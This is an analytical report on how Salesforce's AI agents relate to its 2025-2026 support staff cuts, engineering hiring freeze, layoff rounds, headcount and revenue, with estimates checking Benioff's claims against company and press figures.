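The argument also gets weaker as agents improve. At 90% accuracy, 1,000 answers contain 100 errors, and at 99% they contain ten. Benioff conceded that "maybe" a future model would be more accurate. His claim that only people can check AI has become less convincing too, since Salesforce's own researchers have used one AI model to judge another's conversations with customers.

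Benioff's second reason doesn't depend on errors. He expects an "explosion" of small and medium businesses because AI makes a business easier to start and lets its staff do more. That could create many jobs, though not necessarily for the people whose work agents take over at Salesforce.

The company kept to this message in 2026. In its annual report, Salesforce (2026) wrote that automating simple tasks lets its support engineers use their time "in a more valuable way". In September, Zahra Bahrololoumi, who runs the business in the UK and Ireland, promoted its commitments there, including plans to increase hiring (Kelly, 2026).

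### Customer support

In December 2024, Benioff said that Salesforce's help site handled about 32,000 conversations per week and that the number passed to employees had fallen from 10,000 to 5,000. The agent had halved that number, but about 22,000 conversations had already been settled without an employee, so the share settled that way rose from 69% to 84%.

Two months later, Salesforce (2025) reported the same 84% resolution rate over 380,000 conversations, but said only 2% had required a person. The agent neither resolved nor escalated the remaining 14%, or about 53,000 conversations. Some of those customers may have given up, and others may have found help another way.

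In late August 2025, Benioff said on the podcast The Logan Bartlett Show that he had cut his support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads". IT Pro's *CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support staff* reports that customers were about equally satisfied with agents and people. *AI Agents Drive 4,000 Job Cuts in Salesforce Support Division* (Morgan, 2025) points out that Benioff had promised "radical augmentation" at a United Nations summit on AI only weeks before the podcast.

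A rough calculation suggests that the help-site agent can't explain the whole cut. *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that agents had handled 1.5 million conversations and people about as many over the same period. If the support staff averaged 7,000 as it shrank, each employee handled about 214 conversations in roughly eight months, or about six per week. Much of their work must therefore take longer than answering a chat message.

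If the old help site would have settled 69% of the agents' conversations anyway, the agents' gain of 16 percentage points is about 235,000 conversations, or the work of roughly 1,100 employees. With the 2% escalation rate instead, the gain is 29 points, or the work of about 2,000 employees, which is still only half of the cut. Both estimates are probably too high, because agents tend to get the easier conversations. But AI may also have helped the remaining employees work faster, which would let Salesforce manage with fewer of them.

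The reported savings are consistent with a real reduction in staff. Benioff told Kahn that support costs had fallen by 17%. That is far less than the 44% fall in staff, but a department that shrinks steadily from 9,000 to 5,000 people averages 22% fewer people over the period than it had at the start, and Salesforce also had to pay for the agents.

Agents replaced people in the conversations the agents resolved, and they helped Salesforce replace people on a large scale across the department. They may have augmented the employees who stayed, who now work with what Benioff called an "omnichannel supervisor." It helps people and agents cooperate, much like the orchestrator in Savarese's scheme.

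Savarese's essay on sharing work came out before the support cuts. In Mitchell's account, Benioff and company spokespeople, rather than Savarese, addressed them. The cuts are compatible with Savarese's scheme, which sets no minimum number of people.

### Where did the 4,000 go?

Salesforce told journalists that it had moved "hundreds" of support employees into professional services, sales and customer success, the department that helps customers get value from their purchases. Even 999 employees would be less than a quarter of the reduction. Kanchwala's later article, *'To Say I'm Gutted Is An Understatement'*, states that the company "redeployed roughly 4,000 roles" in 2025. That figure conflicts with Salesforce's own statement, which is the better evidence, and may be a garbled version of Benioff's number.

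Some of the 4,000 probably quit or retired and weren't replaced, because Salesforce had stopped hiring support staff by July 2025. If 15% of support staff left in a normal year, about 900 of the original 9,000 would have left in eight months.

Layoffs are harder to estimate. Salesforce cut only 93 jobs in Washington state in September 2025, and those were not necessarily support jobs. According to *Salesforce Cuts Costs as Stock Slides. Is the Turnaround Case Real?* (Thoelcke, 2026), the company's restructuring charge was only $4 million in the quarter that ended in July 2025. That would pay for 200 layoffs at $20,000 in severance per person. The support department was shrinking fast that quarter, so either Salesforce laid off few of the people who left it or it recorded their severance elsewhere.

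Even with the highest figure for transfers and the guess of 900 unfilled jobs, about 2,100 positions are still unexplained. They could include layoffs in other months, contractors whom Benioff counted as "heads", or whole teams that moved to another part of the company. Salesforce could settle this with three numbers, but Mitchell's account of its statement includes only "hundreds".

A former employee accused Benioff of lying about the cuts and wrote on LinkedIn that Salesforce's AI was "not ready for primetime". When analysts asked about the cuts on the September earnings call, Benioff said that people found it hard to grasp "what's possible" and that some executives were talking "absolute nonsense". Neither statement establishes how many people lost their jobs.

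### Engineers and salespeople

Benioff had also stopped adding software engineers and lawyers by July 2025. In June 2026 he extended the engineering freeze for another year, crediting a 30% rise in productivity, according to Tech Times' *Salesforce Will Not Hire More Software Engineers Next Year* (2026). His engineers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to move software from one system to another in 13 days, a job that would have taken 231 days.

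That project went about 18 times as fast, which is consistent with a gain of only 30%. If a quarter of engineers' work sped up that much and the rest stayed the same, their total output would rise by about 30%.

Whether the hiring freeze replaced anyone depends on the company's earlier hiring plans. With a 30% productivity gain, 100 engineers do what 130 did before. If Salesforce would otherwise have hired ten more, AI replaced those ten and added the output of another twenty. If it would have hired nobody, the whole gain is augmentation.

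The freeze doesn't seem to be absolute. Salesforce has hired senior engineers away from Microsoft, according to *Salesforce is cutting 133 more jobs. The filings don’t mention AI* (Stan, 2026). The company also puts some of its savings into AI. *Salesforce lays off more employees in new round of cuts* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Benioff expected to spend close to $300 million on Anthropic's models in 2026, mostly for coding. That would pay for about 1,200 engineers at $250,000 each.

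By contrast, Salesforce was hiring salespeople and customer success staff in July 2025 because companies, at least for now, need a lot of help to build agents that work.

Sales also has the best example of agents doing work that people weren't doing. Salesforce had never called back tens or even hundreds of thousands of leads, or possible customers. An agent that contacts them takes no work from employees and may bring salespeople customers. But agents have also taken over research and lead qualification, which means sorting promising leads from the rest. The junior salespeople who used to do this work are now moving toward customer success, according to Salesforce's *FY26 Stakeholder Impact Report*. They keep their jobs, but the company may need fewer beginners in sales.

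### The 2026 layoffs

Salesforce made at least four rounds of job cuts in 2026. Silverman describes the first and last rounds in *Salesforce Suffers Stock Slide Amid Layoffs Report, Cyberattack*, Sunil describes the June round, and Stan describes the August round.

| Round | Known size | Work affected |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Fewer than 1,000 | Marketing, product management, data analytics, Agentforce |
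| June | 86 in California, plus others in Washington state and abroad | Sales, administration, technology and product |
| August | 133 (59 in Washington state, 74 in San Francisco) | Mostly engineering in Washington |
| November | Undisclosed | IT compliance and content strategy, among others |

The June and August rounds are easy to confuse because the 86 Californians in the June round stayed on the payroll until August 7, just as news of the next 133 cuts came out. Those 133 jobs were to end starting October 5.

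The three rounds of known size add up to at most about 1,200 jobs, or 1.5% of the staff. The true total is higher because it also includes the November round and the cuts abroad. Salesforce recorded $286 million in restructuring charges in the quarter that ended in January 2026, according to Thoelcke. Its severance is at most 30 weeks of base pay for most employees, so even 1,000 people who each earned $200,000 would receive about $115 million. The rest of the charges would have to come from other costs, such as surplus offices, or from unreported cuts.

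Neither of the August filings mentions AI. The Washington notice rules out relocation and contracting out, but doesn't state the cause. Stan argues that the number of engineers on the list complicates the idea that AI is eliminating routine work. This evidence may be weaker than Stan thinks, because Benioff himself reports some of the largest gains from AI in coding. KIRO 7's *Salesforce to lay off 59 employees in Seattle and Bellevue* (2026) also lists jobs in marketing, product management and technical support. The same round of layoffs included a vice president of sustainability, whose job is unlikely to have been taken over by an agent.

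### Total headcount

Salesforce's total workforce grew by about 6,900, or 9%, in the same year that customer support lost 4,000 jobs. The company had more than 76,400 employees in January 2025, according to Outlook Business' *AI Agents Replaced 4,000 Customer Support Jobs at Salesforce*, and 83,334 a year later, according to Salesforce's annual report.

But some of the new employees came with Informatica, a data management company that Salesforce finished buying just before the January 2026 count. Salesforce's other staff grew only if Informatica brought fewer than 6,900 people. Informatica probably brought fewer, because 6,900 people would be 8% of the combined workforce, and Informatica supplies only about 4% of revenue. The next count will also include acquired employees if Salesforce completes its purchase of Braze, agreed in October 2026.

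Revenue rose by 10% in the same fiscal year, to $41.5 billion. Excluding Informatica's employees, headcount must have grown more slowly than that, so revenue per employee rose. This is consistent with agents augmenting employees, but higher prices could also explain it.

Salesforce's impact report estimates the savings more directly. Slackbot, an AI assistant in the company's messaging program, reached 42,000 employees in two months and, by the company's own calculation, saved them 138,000 hours per week. That is about 3.3 hours each, or 8% of a 40-hour week. The total equals the working time of 3,450 people, but it is spread across too many employees to eliminate any single job.

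### Automation, restructuring or salesmanship?

Benioff says Salesforce cut support jobs because agents do the work. The fall in escalated conversations and steady customer satisfaction support his explanation. But automation doesn't force a company to cut jobs. Mitchell mentions that ServiceNow, a rival, kept its headcount steady even though AI was handling 75% of its support queries.

Salesforce had other reasons to save money. FastForward's *Benioff says AI replaced 4K customer service reps* suggests that the support cuts could also reflect new pressure from activist investors, who buy shares in a company and push it to change. Salesforce's share price fell 28% between the start of 2026 and November. Reported revenue grew 11% in the quarter to July, but Thoelcke calculates that it grew only about 6% without Informatica.

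Financial distress is a less convincing motive for the staff cuts. Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) puts revenue for the quarter to October at $11.6 billion, up 13%, or about 8% without Informatica. The operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, rose from 21.3% to 22.8%. A company that is growing moderately and wants higher margins has a motive to cut staff with or without agents.

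Benioff also gains from giving AI the credit. Saying that Salesforce needed fewer people because of its own product advertises that product, while admitting that it had too many people would be embarrassing. On the September 2025 earnings call, he answered the question about support jobs by promising to "reduce everybody's support cost". But talk of augmentation helps him sell subscriptions for human users, so he has a commercial reason to make either claim, depending on the audience.

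Automation probably explains a substantial part of the support cuts, though less than Benioff implied. Ordinary restructuring seems to explain most of the 2026 layoffs better, since they were spread thinly across many departments, including some where agents do little. Engineering is the hardest to judge, because better coding tools and a wish for higher margins would both lead to a hiring freeze.

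### Retraining and entry-level jobs

In July 2025, Benioff was asked how employees would move to new positions, and he pointed to Trailhead, Salesforce's free online training platform. "I don't think it's super complicated," he told Kahn. He said people needed a "beginner's mind" and that there were plenty of open jobs. A year later, in August, Trailhead's team was among those that lost jobs, according to a report that Thoelcke cites.

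The company has since made this a four-part policy of "redesign, reskill, redeploy and rebalance". According to its impact report, technical support engineers have moved into renewals, customer success and a newer job, "forward deployed engineer", which involves building agents alongside a customer's staff. The newer job is a step up for a support engineer, but it requires different skills, and the report doesn't give the number who have moved into it.

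Salesforce also filled nearly 40% of its open roles with existing employees in the year to January 2026. This helps people whose old work is disappearing, but it doesn't by itself protect the total number of jobs, because each move leaves a vacancy that the company may decide not to fill.

People who don't yet work at Salesforce benefit less from such a policy. When Kahn asked what the hiring freezes meant for young people, Benioff said, "We haven't seen negative impacts play out," and then talked about the growth of small businesses. The impact report describes several entry routes for newcomers, including a ten-week course for students. Every student who completed the course went on to an internship, but the report doesn't give the number of students or the share of interns who later got a job.
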